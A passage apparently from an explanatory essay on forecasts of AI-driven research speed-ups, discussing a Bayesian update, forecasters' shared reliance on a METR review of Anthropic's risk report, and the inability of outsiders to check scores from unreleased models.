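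(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29%.

Someone who trusted the August model should still have thought the large speed-up unlikely. The team changed their forecast by more than that model justified, which makes sense if they had little confidence in the 4% to begin with. They also cited other evidence, such as Anthropic's data on the share of its research that AI could do, but called METR's report the biggest single source.

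Much of the apparent agreement in November came from the same report. Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all reasoned from it, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access to the company. If METR misjudged the redacted evidence, all of these assessments are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Their conclusions still differed. Davidson was less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would keep accelerating, and in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

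Outsiders cannot yet repeat the central measurement. Mowshowitz notes that if the graph shows only Anthropic's public models, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, without a lasting change in pace. The case for a lasting change relies on scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Independent testers can check those scores only if the company releases the same models.
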